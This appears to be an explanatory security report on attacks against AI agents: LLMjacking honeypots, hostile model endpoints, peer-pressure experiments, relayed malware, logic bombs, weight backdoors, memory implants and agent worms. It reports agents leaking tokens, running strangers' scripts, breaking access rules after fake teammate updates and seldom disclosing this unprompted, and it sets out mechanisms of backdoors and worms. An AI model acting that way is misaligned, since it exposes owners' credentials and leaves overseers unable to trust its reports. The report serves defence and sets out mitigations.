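Other honeypots have recorded attempts to get more than computing power. The gateway program LiteLLM holds a company's keys for several model providers. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* (2026) reports almost 3,000 attempts, from more than 20 addresses, to make decoy gateways send their keys to the attacker. Akamai also ran a decoy model service and found attackers delivering a program that mines cryptocurrency and opens a backdoor. The program can run commands with the same rights as Ollama, so an attacker who installed it on a real server could read any agent files that Ollama's account can.

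Taking over an exposed MCP server comes closer to taking over an agent, because the server supplies the agent's tools. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* lists source code, customer databases and a command line among the things such servers may expose. An intruder could use the agent's tools without manipulating its model, though the agent itself would still follow its owner's instructions.

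The clearest evidence of attempts to attack agents themselves comes from a decoy that Pillar Security built to look like Clawdbot, as OpenClaw was then called. *Caught in the wild real attack traffic targeting exposed Clawdbot gateways* describes visitors who checked that the system was genuine, listed its agents and connected machines, then tried to read its settings and past conversations and run commands. Because the system was a decoy, these attempts show only what the visitors wanted, but on a real installation they could have given them the agent's credentials and authority.

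### Three operators on Zenity's decoys

Symantec's researchers stress that Skynet's stolen model drives the attack and doesn't just answer questions. Zenity Labs had seen this in March 2026. Its report covers March to May but dates all three main cases to 19 and 20 March. In each, an operator used one of Zenity's decoys as the model behind an existing agent or set of tools.

One operator sent a 140,000-character prompt containing the instructions for Strix, an agent for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The target was a real French auction site. The instructions were to take at least 2,000 steps without asking permission and to hide the name Strix from the target. Much of this text probably came with the program, since Zenity lists similar phrases as signs by which defenders can recognise Strix. The operator chose the target and repeatedly commanded the agent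 to retry, which suggests that a person was steering it. Zenity blocked the attempt before it was complete.

Another operator checked which models a decoy offered, then sent it the definitions of 150 tools from HexStrike AI, an open-source toolkit for attacking networks, websites and cloud systems. The operator didn't then name a target, so this may have been a test of the set-up.

In the last case, a user had connected Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to a decoy LiteLLM gateway with a placeholder key. The user had replaced the agent's standing instructions with a role for analysing how websites work and told it not to raise legal or ethical objections. However, the user's own messages in 18 requests were only tests such as "hello". The requests also revealed a GitHub username and a project, which Zenity traced to a probable operator.

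All three operators had prepared to use a stranger's model for offensive work, but only the Strix case included a live target. Zenity reports no successful break-in. Some of the other people using Zenity's decoys seem to have wanted only to save money. One group ran a main agent and five helpers on a schedule and turned to the exposed service when its paid credits ran out.

The attack doesn't require a flaw in the software. Ollama has no built-in password check. It normally accepts connections only from the same machine, but owners often change that setting. LiteLLM accepts outside connections by default and checks keys only if the owner sets a master key. Zenity advises owners to keep both programs off the public internet and to require real authentication. Owners can also inspect incoming requests, because 150 attack tools are easy to spot there.

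### Resale and real losses

Evidence of actual losses comes from cases that did not involve Skynet. Google's security company Mandiant responded to several incidents in 2026 in which attackers broke into companies' cloud accounts and used up their model allowances. The fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a day in some cases, and reached $1 million in the worst case before anyone stopped the abuse. In another case, a botnet used leaked credentials to make millions of model requests in about 24 hours. Google also found underground shops, which it calls "LLM Mixers", reselling such access.

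Pillar Security had described a similar trade in January 2026. It recorded 35,000 attack sessions in a campaign it named Operation Bizarre Bazaar. Infobae reports that Pillar also identified a seller using the name "Hecker", who offered cheap access to more than 30 model providers for cryptocurrency or PayPal payments. Like Symantec's 127,000 requests, Pillar's sessions measure attackers' activity, not victims. Techzine reports that by the end of January, 60% of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign to find MCP servers. That campaign apparently had different aims, so a total for "attacks on AI services" combines people who want free computing with people who may want access to a company's systems.

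### When the model service is the attacker

Resale also endangers the buyer, because a hostile model service can spy on and control the agent that uses it.

On 31 August 2026, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks on the internet, published an experiment that shows how an agent can end up on the wrong service. One of its researchers ran a honeypot that posed as an Ollama server with a few ordinary models. Strangers then began requesting models it didn't offer (Ullrich, 2026, *SANS Stormcast Tuesday, September 1st, 2026*). Somebody had apparently found the server and advertised it as offering a much better model.

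One of the honeypot's visitors was a real coding agent. According to OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap*, the data it sent included its session history, file system output, the folders it was working in and a description of its tools. The honeypot didn't have to request any of this. If the agent had read a file containing a password, the password could have been in that data too.

The service could also have replied with a tool call. An agent's software treats the reply as the model's decision and, in a mode that doesn't ask the user, runs the command with the user's rights. This is a more direct hijack than prompt injection, which has to get past a model that may recognise it, as Claude did with hackerbot-claw's instruction file. A hostile service writes the reply itself, and there may be no model behind it, so safety training gives no protection and only the software on the user's side can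 still stop the command.

The experiment shows the exposure but not an attack. The honeypot triggered no tool calls, and the known recipient of the session was a researcher. Security Arsenal's *Malicious 'Free' LLM Endpoints Are Harvesting Coding-Agent Sessions* (2026) gives a sound explanation of the mechanism, but its title claims more than this evidence supports. People who misuse exposed models take the same risk. Zenity's Codex user gave away a project this way, and an agent in Skynet mode, which runs tools without asking, would be especially vulnerable to a hostile service.

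Security Arsenal mainly advises keeping a list of approved model services and blocking agents from connecting to any others. It also recommends keeping credentials out of folders that an agent reads and requiring approval for commands and file changes. If an agent has already used a suspicious service, its owner should replace every credential the agent could have read and check the code it touched and the machine it ran on.

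## Agents that persuade other agents to give up secrets or run code

An attacker can also try asking an agent for its password. In autumn 2026, the company AE Studio tested whether coding agents would give away a secret token and run a stranger's script if a group of other agents offered them help in return. Some agents did, although their instructions told them to keep the token secret.

### A help forum with a price

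AE Studio ran the test as an internal hackathon sponsored by the nonprofit AI Alignment Foundation. Each agent had to repair a faulty pricing service while guarding the token. It could also visit a forum where 24 other agents had the solution. On Moltbook, attackers had to lure passing agents with public posts, but these agents came to the forum because they were stuck. To get help, they first had to post the token and run an installation script.

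TechRadar's *Replacement threat drives AI agents to execute unauthorized scripts* reports that in 181 trials with this forum, agents posted the token 15% of the time and ran the script 24% of the time. On an ordinary help forum, the figures were 2% and 0%.

TechRadar attributes the difference to pressure from the swarm, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of agents. The 24 agents also made a demand, and neither TechRadar nor Head Topics' *AI Agents Breach Security Under Swarm Pressure in AE Studio Tests* mentions one on the ordinary forum. A single agent making the same demand might have been just as effective.

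The demand to run the script was more dangerous than the demand for the token. A token gives access to particular systems until someone revokes it, whereas a script runs with the agent's own rights and can read whatever the agent can, usually including the token. An agent that refused to post its token but ran the script could have lost the token anyway. Agents may have run the script more readily because installing software is a normal part of programming. The 24% is only the rate at which agents ran untrusted code. How much damage the script could have caused is unknown, because neither account describes what it did.

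In a separate set of 49 runs, nobody told the agents about the forum. According to a social media post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *AI Agents Security Risk* (2026), only leftover notes pointed to it. Head Topics reports that 80% of the agents opened the forum and 59% signed up, but only three posted the token and only five ran the script.

AE Studio also tested the effect of a threat. Some agents were told that this was their last attempt and that another agent would replace them if they failed, and 34% of them ran the script, compared with 19% of those that faced no threat. ETV Bharat says the threat came from the agents on the forum, while TechRadar, which quotes AE Studio's chief scientist, says it came from the researchers. If TechRadar is right, an owner who pressures an agent to finish a job could make that agent easier for a stranger to exploit.

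### Which models gave in

AE Studio tested nine models from six developers:

- DeepSeek V4 Flash
- GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai
- Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI
- GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-6.1-Sol, from OpenAI
- Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google
- Claude Sonnet 5.5, from Anthropic

GPT-6.1-Sol refused every request from the swarm in 50 trials. Most of the leaked secrets came from DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM-5.3. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have no complete score because their providers' content filters cut the trials short. Head Topics adds that the Claude model refused to take part. Its refusal kept the token safe but left the pricing service broken.

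Neither Head Topics nor TechRadar gives a rate for each model, and the average hides large differences between them. If GPT-6.1-Sol's 50 trials were all among the 181, the other models together posted the token in about 21% of their trials and ran the script in about a third. GPT-6.1-Sol's 50 trials without a failure don't prove it is immune, because a model that failed 2% of the time would still have a better than one-in-three chance of the same result.

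TechRadar links the leaks to price. GPT-6.1-Sol costs $2 per million tokens of input, GLM-5.3 costs $1.40 and DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.30. Diogo de Lucena, AE Studio's chief scientist, emphasises that the leaking models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. He argues that such models will always be harder to control, and worries that many startups choose them to save money. The reported results can't show whether price or open weights better explains the leaks, because the models also differ in age and ability. Results for Kimi K3, which is also open-weight, would help, but neither outlet gives them.

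Whichever explanation is correct, De Lucena recommends keeping keys and other secrets where the agent can't reach them, and assuming that outsiders can access anything the model can.

### Teammates who changed their minds

The security company Check Point distinguished the influence of an argument for breaking a rule from the influence of others' example in breaking it. According to @IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, Check Point published its results on 12 October 2026.

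*AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, by Laurmaa, a research engineer at Check Point, describes a test in which an agent on a finance team had to write a report. The agent needed a file from a folder that its instructions forbade it to open. To obey, it had to report that it was stuck and ask for help. Before each step, it read updates from ten teammates on a shared board. Only the tested agent was a real model. Check Point wrote the teammates' messages in advance so that it could repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

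Check Point adjusted the task so that the agent would break the rule about half the time without any outside influence. The actual rate was 33% in one series of tests and 44% in another, so each result has to be compared with the baseline from its own series.

| What the teammates did | Baseline | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the restriction no longer applied | 33% | 11% |
| Argued that the benefit outweighed the cost | 33% | 9% |
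| Asked the agent to return a favour | 33% | 17% |
| One teammate changed its mind | 33% | 48% |
| Four teammates changed their minds | 44% | 74% |
| Eight teammates changed their minds | 44% | 98% |

All three kinds of direct persuasion made the agent more obedient. When a teammate told the agent it was choosing the worse option, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical".

In the run that Laurmaa describes, one teammate posted that it agreed with the rule and would not open the folder, and six others posted that they would comply too. In their next update, the teammates reported that they had reconsidered and opened the file. They gave no reasons and didn't ask the agent to do anything, but the agent opened the folder on its next turn.

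### How both results can hold

Laurmaa suggests that the agent recognised open advocacy as pressure, but treated a change of mind as new information. This fits the table, where the agent became more cautious when teammates insisted that the restriction no longer applied, even though they also claimed that several of them had already read the file. Hearing that others had read it therefore can't have been enough. The senders of the successful messages had all first sided with the rule and then asked for nothing. Models learn in training to refuse harmful requests, but a colleague's progress report contains no request.

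The agent may also have concluded, plausibly, that the restriction no longer applied. On the few occasions when it explained why it had opened the folder, it cited an unverified message saying so. Colleagues who accept a rule and later ignore it seem to confirm such a message. If so, the agent was careless about checking facts and was not simply copying its colleagues.

Models can also follow a crowd for no reason. PsyPost describes an experiment with groups of agents, starting at 50, in which each agent held one of two meaningless opinions, represented by random letters. The agents repeatedly saw what everyone else had chosen and picked again. Groups running GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus, both now old models, ended in complete agreement, although nobody had told them to conform. In a ScienceAlert report on what appears to be the same study, the researcher Giordano De Marzo warns that well-behaved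 agents could settle into harmful behaviour "purely through conformity". The experiment didn't test this, because no agent had to break a rule to agree with the others.

The 98% figure comes from one scenario and a single model that Check Point doesn't name, and @IT warns against expecting the same rate elsewhere. An agent that is already undecided is also the easiest to sway, and teammates might have little effect on one that almost never breaks a rule.

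An open demand worked in AE Studio's test but not in Check Point's. The results may not conflict, because the agents had different incentives to begin with. Check Point's agent needed the forbidden file, so it broke the rule in a third of runs without any persuasion, and pressure could lower that rate. AE Studio's agents had little reason to post a token until the forum demanded it, so the demand could hardly lower a rate that was already close to zero. The offers also differed, since Check Point's teammate asked for a favour in return for past help, whereas AE Studio's forum withheld the solution until the agent posted a token. The choice of model probably matters too. Check Point used what Laurmaa calls a leading frontier model, and GPT-6.1-Sol also refused direct requests.

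An agent may follow another agent's bad advice when the advice fits with everything else it has read. The South Korean newspaper 서울신문's *승인은 나중에 받자” 부추기자…AI 에이전트, 기밀정보 무단 공개* (2026) reports on a preprint by researchers at New York University Abu Dhabi, McGill University and elsewhere. The researchers tested six recent models on 3,360 tasks in 16 simulated workplaces. Some workplaces contained a boss who wanted the work done at once and approved later, a stored memory of earlier exceptions to the rules, or another agent that advised skipping a safety step. Agents disclosed confidential information without permission in 16.5% of cases when none of these were present and in 60.1% when two were combined.

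With all three, it fell to 50.3%. Perhaps so many excuses at once made the request look suspicious, as open pressure did in Check Point's test, but 서울신문 doesn't report any test of this explanation. It also gives no figure for the colleague's advice alone, so we can't attribute the rise to the other agent.

An attacker could exploit Check Point's finding without getting any teammate to break a rule. Anyone who can post to the shared board can fake a message in which an agent says it has changed its mind, and one such message raised the rate from 33% to 48%. A filter for malicious instructions would miss the message because it contains none. In a follow-up test, messages from agents that really had opened the folder were as influential as the fake ones, so one agent's violation could lead to others.

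Laurmaa recommends treating messages from other agents as untrusted and raising an alarm when several agents abandon the same rule within a short time. His main advice is to enforce access rules outside the model. Check Point sells a product that does this, but the advice is sound, because ordinary file permissions could have blocked the folder regardless of what the teammates posted.

### What the agents admitted afterwards

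AE Studio's agents seldom reported what they had done unless asked. Of the 43 agents that gave up the token, eight told their users unprompted, and all 43 admitted it when asked directly. Of the 117 that ran the script, 15 told their users unprompted, and 109 admitted it when asked. These totals are too large to come from the 181 trials alone, so they must include the other runs.

An owner who suspects a leak can ask the agent whether it shared a credential and has a good chance of getting a truthful answer, at least from these models. But the owner would usually learn nothing about the leak from the agent's final summary alone, and the stolen token would keep working.

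Check Point found that asking for reasons is less reliable. Its agent opened the folder more than 400 times after at least one teammate had changed its mind. It never named a teammate as the reason, and in about 90% of these cases it gave no explanation. Check Point detected the influence only by comparing hundreds of otherwise identical runs. By contrast, one of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 cited its peers' example in a message quoted by Forward Future.

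Someone investigating a single incident has no such comparison runs. Laurmaa therefore advises recording, in order, every message an agent received before it acted. Otherwise the log may show only that the agent broke a rule, while the messages that led to it are stored in other agents' records or not at all.

### Malware that arrived as a colleague's request

The teammates in Check Point's test had no authority over the agent, but in many systems one agent's job is to carry out instructions from another. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether 18 models would install malware in that situation. The models were available in July 2025 and included GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have since overtaken them all.

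The malware, which let the attacker control the machine remotely, reached the models in three ways. In the direct attack, someone typed the malicious command into a prompt for an agent that could use a command line. In the retrieval attack, the researchers hid the command in a document as tiny white text on a white background, and the agent read it while answering a user's harmless question. In the relayed attack, the agent that read the document could not use a command line, so it passed the command to another agent that could.

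| How the command arrived | Models that ran it at least once | Older figure |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by a user | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | 41.2% |
| Hidden in a document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | 52.9% |
| Sent by another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | 82.4% |

A later survey still quotes the older figures. They correspond to 7, 9 and 14 out of 17 models, so they probably come from an earlier round of tests. A request from another agent was the most effective attack in both rounds, but its lead over the direct attack shrank from seven models to one.

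These percentages are the share of models that ran the malware at least once, not attack success rates. Lupinacci and colleagues gave each model up to 18 chances, from six prompts with up to three tries each. The success rates of individual prompts are more informative. The most effective prompt had a success rate of 77.8% when it came from a document and 100% when it came through another agent.

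The best evidence that models are especially vulnerable to other agents comes from three models that resisted some of the attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 did not run the malware when the command was in a document, and Llama 4 resisted both the document and the direct prompt. All three ran the malware when another agent sent the command. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy, and claim that their set-up rules out any other cause.

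That claim is too strong, because more than the sender changed. The agent that received the relayed command had been set up solely to carry out the other agent's instructions. The direct and retrieved prompts also surrounded the command with urgent demands and orders to disregard what the model knew, while the relayed version contained only the command. The model may have complied because the request didn't look suspicious, whoever sent it. This would fit Check Point's finding that open pressure made its agent wary. The researchers could have tested this explanation by having a person send the same bare command to the same agent.

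In the direct attack, five models recognised the command as malicious and ran it anyway. Lupinacci and colleagues call this "capability implies permission", meaning that a model treats having a tool as permission to use it. Their instructions to the agents asked them only in general terms to work securely, so the results don't show how models behave with more careful instructions.

The attacks' success depended heavily on what the agent's tools could do. The researchers repeated the attacks on three of the models with agents that could only use ping, a program that checks whether another computer responds. A user or a document could still get the malware to run by attaching the command to the computer's address. The relayed attack failed on all three models because the receiving agent kept only the address. But when the agent had a file-search program that can also start other programs, the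 relayed attack worked on all three. A limited tool therefore protects an agent only if nobody can use it to launch other programs.

In the main tests, the attacker gained the rights of an ordinary user, not an administrator. If an agent runs under its owner's account, those rights could still include access to the owner's files and stored credentials. The user was unlikely to notice the attack, because all 18 models answered the harmless question correctly while the malware ran.

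### Protocol pivoting

The relayed attack has the same structure as what Syed Anas Mohiuddin calls protocol pivoting, in which one agent passes a stranger's instruction to the next as a routine task. In computer security, pivoting means using one compromised system to reach another that the attacker can't contact directly. Here the attacker reaches the next agent through the channel agents normally use to give each other work, for instance over MCP.

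The attack is most useful when the next agent is an internal one with more powerful tools. That agent can check that a known colleague sent the task, but the check doesn't reveal that a stranger suggested it, and the agent carries out the task with its own credentials.

Markus Vervier objects that this is prompt injection under another name. He is right about how the attack starts, since the first agent would have nothing to forward if it ignored the stranger's instruction.

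By the second step, when the task reaches the internal agent, it may no longer contain wording that identifies it as an injection. In the test by Lupinacci and colleagues, the receiving agent needed no jailbreak. An injection detector between the two agents could pass such a task as normal, so a company that checks only for suspicious text would have to catch the attack at the first agent.

A company can instead limit what a forwarded task can do. Its software could record where each task began and give the internal agent only the permissions of the person or document that started it. A task that began with a stranger's email then could not make the agent open the customer database, even if a trusted colleague had forwarded it. The permission check has to run outside both models, because a hijacked agent could claim that its owner had approved the task.

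## What a logic bomb in an agent looks like

In the malware tests by Lupinacci and colleagues, the victim agents acted as soon as they received the command. A logic bomb does its harm later, possibly months after it is planted, and the agent behaves normally in the meantime. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) examines how this could happen to many agents at once. Matsuoka, of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, calls the scenario "Order 66" after the order in *Star Wars* that activates soldiers' hidden implants and makes them turn on their commanders.

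In his example, a company runs the same agent on its developers' laptops and its software-testing servers, and also uses it to manage its cloud systems. A popular skill or a shared memory record contains a dormant rule. When certain details appear together in a message, the agent should forward the message and ask to delete every repository, stored file and backup it can reach. Nothing happens for months. Then somebody includes those details in a routine email about a technical incident, and the agents read it automatically.

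The example is invented. As of 5 August 2026, Matsuoka had found no public record of an attack that went through all these stages, though researchers or real attackers had shown each kind of mechanism separately. He ran no experiments, so his analysis shows how the parts could fit together but not how likely that is.

### Implant, trigger, authority and reach

The implant (the dormant rule) is separate from the trigger (the email). The email has no effect on an agent that lacks the rule, and the rule may never do anything if no such email arrives. Each looks less suspicious without the other, and deleting the email doesn't remove the rule.

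Someone other than the person who planted a backdoor may trigger it. Matsuoka points out that others could discover the trigger or obtain it from a leak, so whoever planted the backdoor can't rely on secrecy to control it. If the trigger is an ordinary event, no attacker has to be present. In *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026), for example, a later harmless request from the user activates the planted instruction.

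A logic bomb can be hidden in an agent's stored notes, start-up instructions or ordinary program code, as well as in the model's weights (the stored numbers that make up the model). An agent can therefore carry one even if nobody has tampered with its model. Testing the model on its own in a chat window would miss most of these hiding places.

The agent's authority limits the damage a logic bomb can do. In Matsuoka's example, two groups of agents have the same rule. Agents in the first group can only draft text, so the worst they can do directly is write a bad draft. Agents in the second have cloud credentials and can delete whatever those credentials allow.

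An attacker can also reach many agents through one common source, without any agent infecting another. In July 2025, an attacker nearly did this by using a token with overly broad permissions to add an instruction to Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant. The instruction directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and Amazon's normal release process distributed it in an official version of the assistant's VS Code extension. According to Amazon, a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running. Matsuoka describes no trigger for the instruction, so the case is evidence about how malicious instructions can be distributed, not an example of a logic bomb.

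Matsuoka writes the conditions for lasting damage across many agents as I ∧ D ∧ T ∧ A ∧ W ∧ U, meaning that all six must hold. Someone has implanted a rule (I), it stays dormant until needed (D), and something triggers it (T). The agent has the authority to act (A) and can reach something valuable (W), and the owner fails to contain the damage or recover from it (U). The attack also needs a way to reach enough agents.

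Since every condition has to hold, a defender only needs to break one. Breaking I, D or T means finding a hidden rule or recognising its trigger, which nobody can do with certainty. A, W and U are easier to control because ordinary software can refuse a deletion or keep a backup out of the agent's reach. A good backup doesn't prevent the deletion, but it can allow the data to be restored.

### Places an implant can sit

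An implant has to remain after a session ends, so a malicious email becomes part of a logic bomb only if the agent saves the email's instructions somewhere the software will load them from later.

| Place | Who can write there | What activates it | What survives a restart | How a defender could find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program code, including hooks and settings | Developers, installed packages, sometimes the agent | A condition in the code, checked when that code runs | The file, until someone removes it | Compare files with a trusted copy; list everything that runs at start-up |
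| Instruction files | The owner, colleagues, often the agent | A situation that the model matches to the instruction | The file, which the software loads again | Read the file and its change history |
| Persistent memory | The agent or a separate memory program, often after reading strangers' text | The software retrieves the note and the model applies it | The note, unless the system deletes or rewrites it | List the notes and where each came from |
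| Skills | The publisher and anyone who controls updates | The agent uses the skill, or its code runs through a hook | The package and any changes it made elsewhere | Inspect it before installing; check every update |
| Model weights | Whoever trains, adapts or stores the model | A pattern in the text the model receives | The altered model, even after the owner clears all notes and files | Compare the weights with the original; test for hidden triggers |

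Attackers have already used hooks and start-up settings. In May 2026, the Mini Shai-Hulud malware spread through about 323 packages on npm, a public repository of JavaScript code. It added a hook to Claude Code's settings that collected credentials again at the start of each session. Sessions start often, so this code had little time to lie dormant, but an attacker could add a rarer condition in the same place. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing detectors, describes a similar skill that, after one use, made every later session download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again.

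*MalSkillBench* contains skills whose helper script rewrites the agent's own prompt. Those changes may remain after the skill is uninstalled.

Memory is the easiest of these places for a stranger to reach indirectly. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who could not open the victim's memory and controlled only a document or web page that the user asked the assistant to read. The attacker used the document to try to make the assistant save a false note about the user, for instance that exported files should always go to a certain address. *MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the usual timing, in which the system updates its memory after one session and reads from it before the next. A restart clears the document from the model's context but leaves the note in memory.

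The planted note still has to reach the model at the right moment. Some systems give the model all their notes every time, while others select those that seem relevant to the new request. Pulipaka and colleagues found that planted notes seldom came up, or had much effect, when the request was about something else. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), an agent's memory system may also summarise notes, merge them or replace old ones with newer ones, which changes how likely the planted note is to reach the model.

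An attacker can put a logic bomb in either a skill's code or its instructions. *SkillScreen* (2026) notes that a skill's header describes when an agent should use it. A broad description gets the skill loaded often, while a narrow one keeps it from loading until a particular kind of task comes up. *MalSkillBench* adds that malicious packages usually run when somebody installs or imports them, whereas a malicious skill runs during a user's task, when reading a password can look like a normal login step.

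Public skill marketplaces scan for malicious skills, but the scanners make many mistakes. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested four scanners that marketplaces use and two community tools. The best overall, a community tool, missed 7.0% of malicious skills and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. The best marketplace scanner missed 4.9% but wrongly flagged 17.8%. An earlier survey confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. If that proportion were right, even the community tool would flag about 40 harmless skills for every malicious one it caught. Users may well learn to ignore the warnings. One scanner used by the marketplace ClawHub advised against installing up to 45.8% of the skills Yang and colleagues looked up.

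Logic bombs are harder to catch than these figures suggest. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) lists hidden triggers that activate later among the ways malicious skills persist. A trial run on an isolated machine will miss such a trigger unless the run happens to meet its condition. Reading the files avoids that problem, but *MalSkills* (2026) warns that the malicious logic may be spread over instructions, scripts and settings, so a reviewer who checks each file separately may find nothing wrong.

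Changing a model's weights requires much better access. An attacker could supply poisoned training data or a tampered copy of the model, the two routes that *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) discusses for coding agents. Microsoft's researchers have also demonstrated a technique, Lazarus, that doesn't require retraining. It alters fewer than ten rarely active neurons (small units inside the model), according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). The altered neurons detect a trigger, such as a change of date, and make the model write the attacker's command. The agent then runs the command with whatever permissions it has.

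The attacker must be able to edit the stored model, for example through a compromised account. Microsoft hasn't seen anyone use the technique in a real attack. The changes are easiest to find by comparing the model with the original, because ordinary retraining alters many weights slightly while Lazarus alters a few by a lot. Microsoft also reports that advanced AI agents can spot such edits. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood of the security company Exabeam objects that Microsoft gives no detection or false-alarm rates, and that catching its own test edits doesn't prove the scanner would catch edits designed to evade it.

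An owner who finds one implant can't assume it is the only one. Replacing the model leaves a planted note in place, and deleting the note doesn't help if a skill writes it again. Matsuoka recommends first revoking the agent's credentials and stopping it from sharing data with other agents. These steps work even before anyone has found the implant. The owner can then rebuild memory, skills and settings from trusted copies, and reconnect the agent only after checking that other agents won't send the old notes back.

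### Conditions in code and in plain language

A conventional logic bomb usually depends on an if-statement, a line of code that carries out an action only when a condition is true. If the condition is that today is the first of the month, the computer compares two numbers, and the same date always gives the same result. The comparison doesn't test whether the action is sensible. The code can fail because of a bug, or because the program isn't running that day, but whenever the line runs, it triggers the action if the condition is true and not otherwise.

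A condition in a notes file can work in one run and fail in the next, because the model has to notice it, interpret it correctly and obey it. The model may overlook one sentence among thousands, or may not have access to today's date. It may also recognise the instruction as suspicious and refuse, as Claude Code did with hackerbot-claw's instruction file.

A trigger written in plain language can also describe a situation, which a simple if-statement can't. For example, the trigger could be an email in which a customer complains about a lost backup, and the model may recognise it in words the attacker never thought of. Matsuoka's list of possible triggers includes combinations of technical terms, a political or geographic context, the presence of a certain tool, and details that build up over several messages. A defender can't test every combination. But a loosely worded condition may also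 fire in situations the attacker didn't intend, which gives the owner a chance to notice the logic bomb early.

Backdoors in the weights don't fit neatly into either form. Microsoft's *detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a poisoned model as having learned a conditional instruction, which sounds like a note stored permanently in the model. Lazarus is closer to an if-statement, because the altered neurons force the output and the model has no chance to refuse. An attacker could also combine the two forms, for instance with a hook that checks the date exactly and then adds an instruction to the model's context.

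### A marker line in the first report of the month

A harmless example shows how the parts work together. Suppose an agent writes a sales report every Monday. In mid-March, it reads a supplier's document that recommends starting the first report of each month with a marker line, and it saves this as a style note. The remaining March reports look normal. On the first Monday in April, the owner asks for the report as usual. The software retrieves the note, and the model identifies this as April's first report and puts the marker line at the top.

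The note is the implant, the request for the first April report is the trigger, and the marker line is the payload. Together they have the structure of a logic bomb, but they aren't one because the marker line does no harm.

Suppose 10,000 agents read the same document. The chances below are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Step | Chance if all earlier steps succeeded | Agents remaining |
|---|---|---|
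| The agent stores the note | 0.6 | 6,000 |
| The software retrieves it for the April report | 0.5 | 3,000 |
| The model obeys it | 0.4 | 1,200 |
| The system authorises the extra line | 0.5 | 600 |

The chance that all four steps succeed is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, so on average 600 of the 10,000 reports would have the marker.

Each chance applies only to the agents that got through the steps above it. The 0.4 means that 40% of the models that have the note in front of them obey it. Only 12% of all 10,000 agents obey, because most never stored or never retrieved the note. Multiplying by 0.12 instead of 0.4 would count those earlier failures twice and predict 180 markers instead of 600. Pulipaka and colleagues measured storage, retrieval and use separately for a similar reason, because a model that rarely stored the note would otherwise leave too few cases for measuring the later steps.

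Matsuoka chooses not to multiply chances like these for real systems. The available studies tested different agents in different settings, so a storage rate from one study may not apply to the agents whose obedience rate was measured in another.

The number of markers could also be far from the average of 600. If the 10,000 agents succeeded or failed independently, the number would nearly always be between 550 and 650. But copies of one model tend to make the same choices, as they did in Anthropic's experiments, and they may also share a memory program and a set of permissions. In the most extreme case, all 10,000 would behave identically, with a 6% chance of 10,000 markers and a 94% chance of none, which still averages 600. A real group would probably fall somewhere in between, so an owner who planned for 600 failures could face thousands.

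The risk also grows over time, because a stored note can take effect in any month. Of the agents that have stored it, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%, would add the marker in a given month. If the months were independent, about 72% of the agents that stored the note would add the marker at least once in a year, which is 43% of the original 10,000. The true figure would probably be lower, because permissions that block the line in April will most likely block it in May too.

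The owner has the most direct control over the last step. A program that compares each report with a fixed template and rejects unknown lines would block all 600 markers, whatever the model wrote. But the 6,000 agents that stored the note would still have it and could use it if somebody later turned the check off.

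## Attacks that copy themselves from agent to agent

All 10,000 agents in the marker-line example read the same supplier's document. If the note had also included an instruction to pass it on, it would have spread as a worm, and the attacker might have needed to reach only one agent. In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) built worms that spread between agents on three open-source frameworks (programs for running agents, like OpenClaw). They withheld the frameworks' names to give the developers time to fix the weaknesses.

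### How a message gets into an agent's files

Zha and Wang call a file or other stored state a persistent carrier if it outlasts a session and can later reach the model or another part of the system that acts on what it reads. Examples include instruction files, memory, task lists, cached summaries and shared chat logs. A file that only a format checker opens is much safer, because its text never reaches anything that decides what the agent does.

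The worm spreads in a loop. An attacker posts a message containing instructions in a channel that an agent reads. The agent saves the instructions, or a summary of them, in a carrier. Later the software loads the carrier into the model's context, where the instructions look like the agent's own notes. The model follows them and posts a similar message in a shared channel, where another agent reads it and the loop starts again.

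The checklist for an agent's scheduled check-in, such as OpenClaw's HEARTBEAT.md, is especially useful to a worm. The software loads the checklist on a timer, and the agent may then post its results where other agents can read them. *Agents of Chaos* left this route largely untested.

Zha and Wang write the dangerous sequence as W ≺ R ≺ A. Untrusted text is written to a carrier (W), a later read brings it into the model's context (R), and the model takes an action that can do harm or spread the text (A). Weeks may pass between these steps, so a filter that checks one message at a time can miss the connection. They conclude that reading is more dangerous than writing for an agent, because a write only stores text while a read can change what the agent does next. This usefully corrects the usual advice to guard writes, but it slightly understates the importance of writes, since the worm could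 no longer persist when they took away an agent's permission to write files.

Zha and Wang built a program that finds carriers automatically by analysing a framework's source code. It maps how data moves through the code, then traces text from every place where the software reads a file to the places where it assembles the model's context. It ranks each carrier mainly by whether its text ends up in the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions, or the user prompt, which normally holds the current request.

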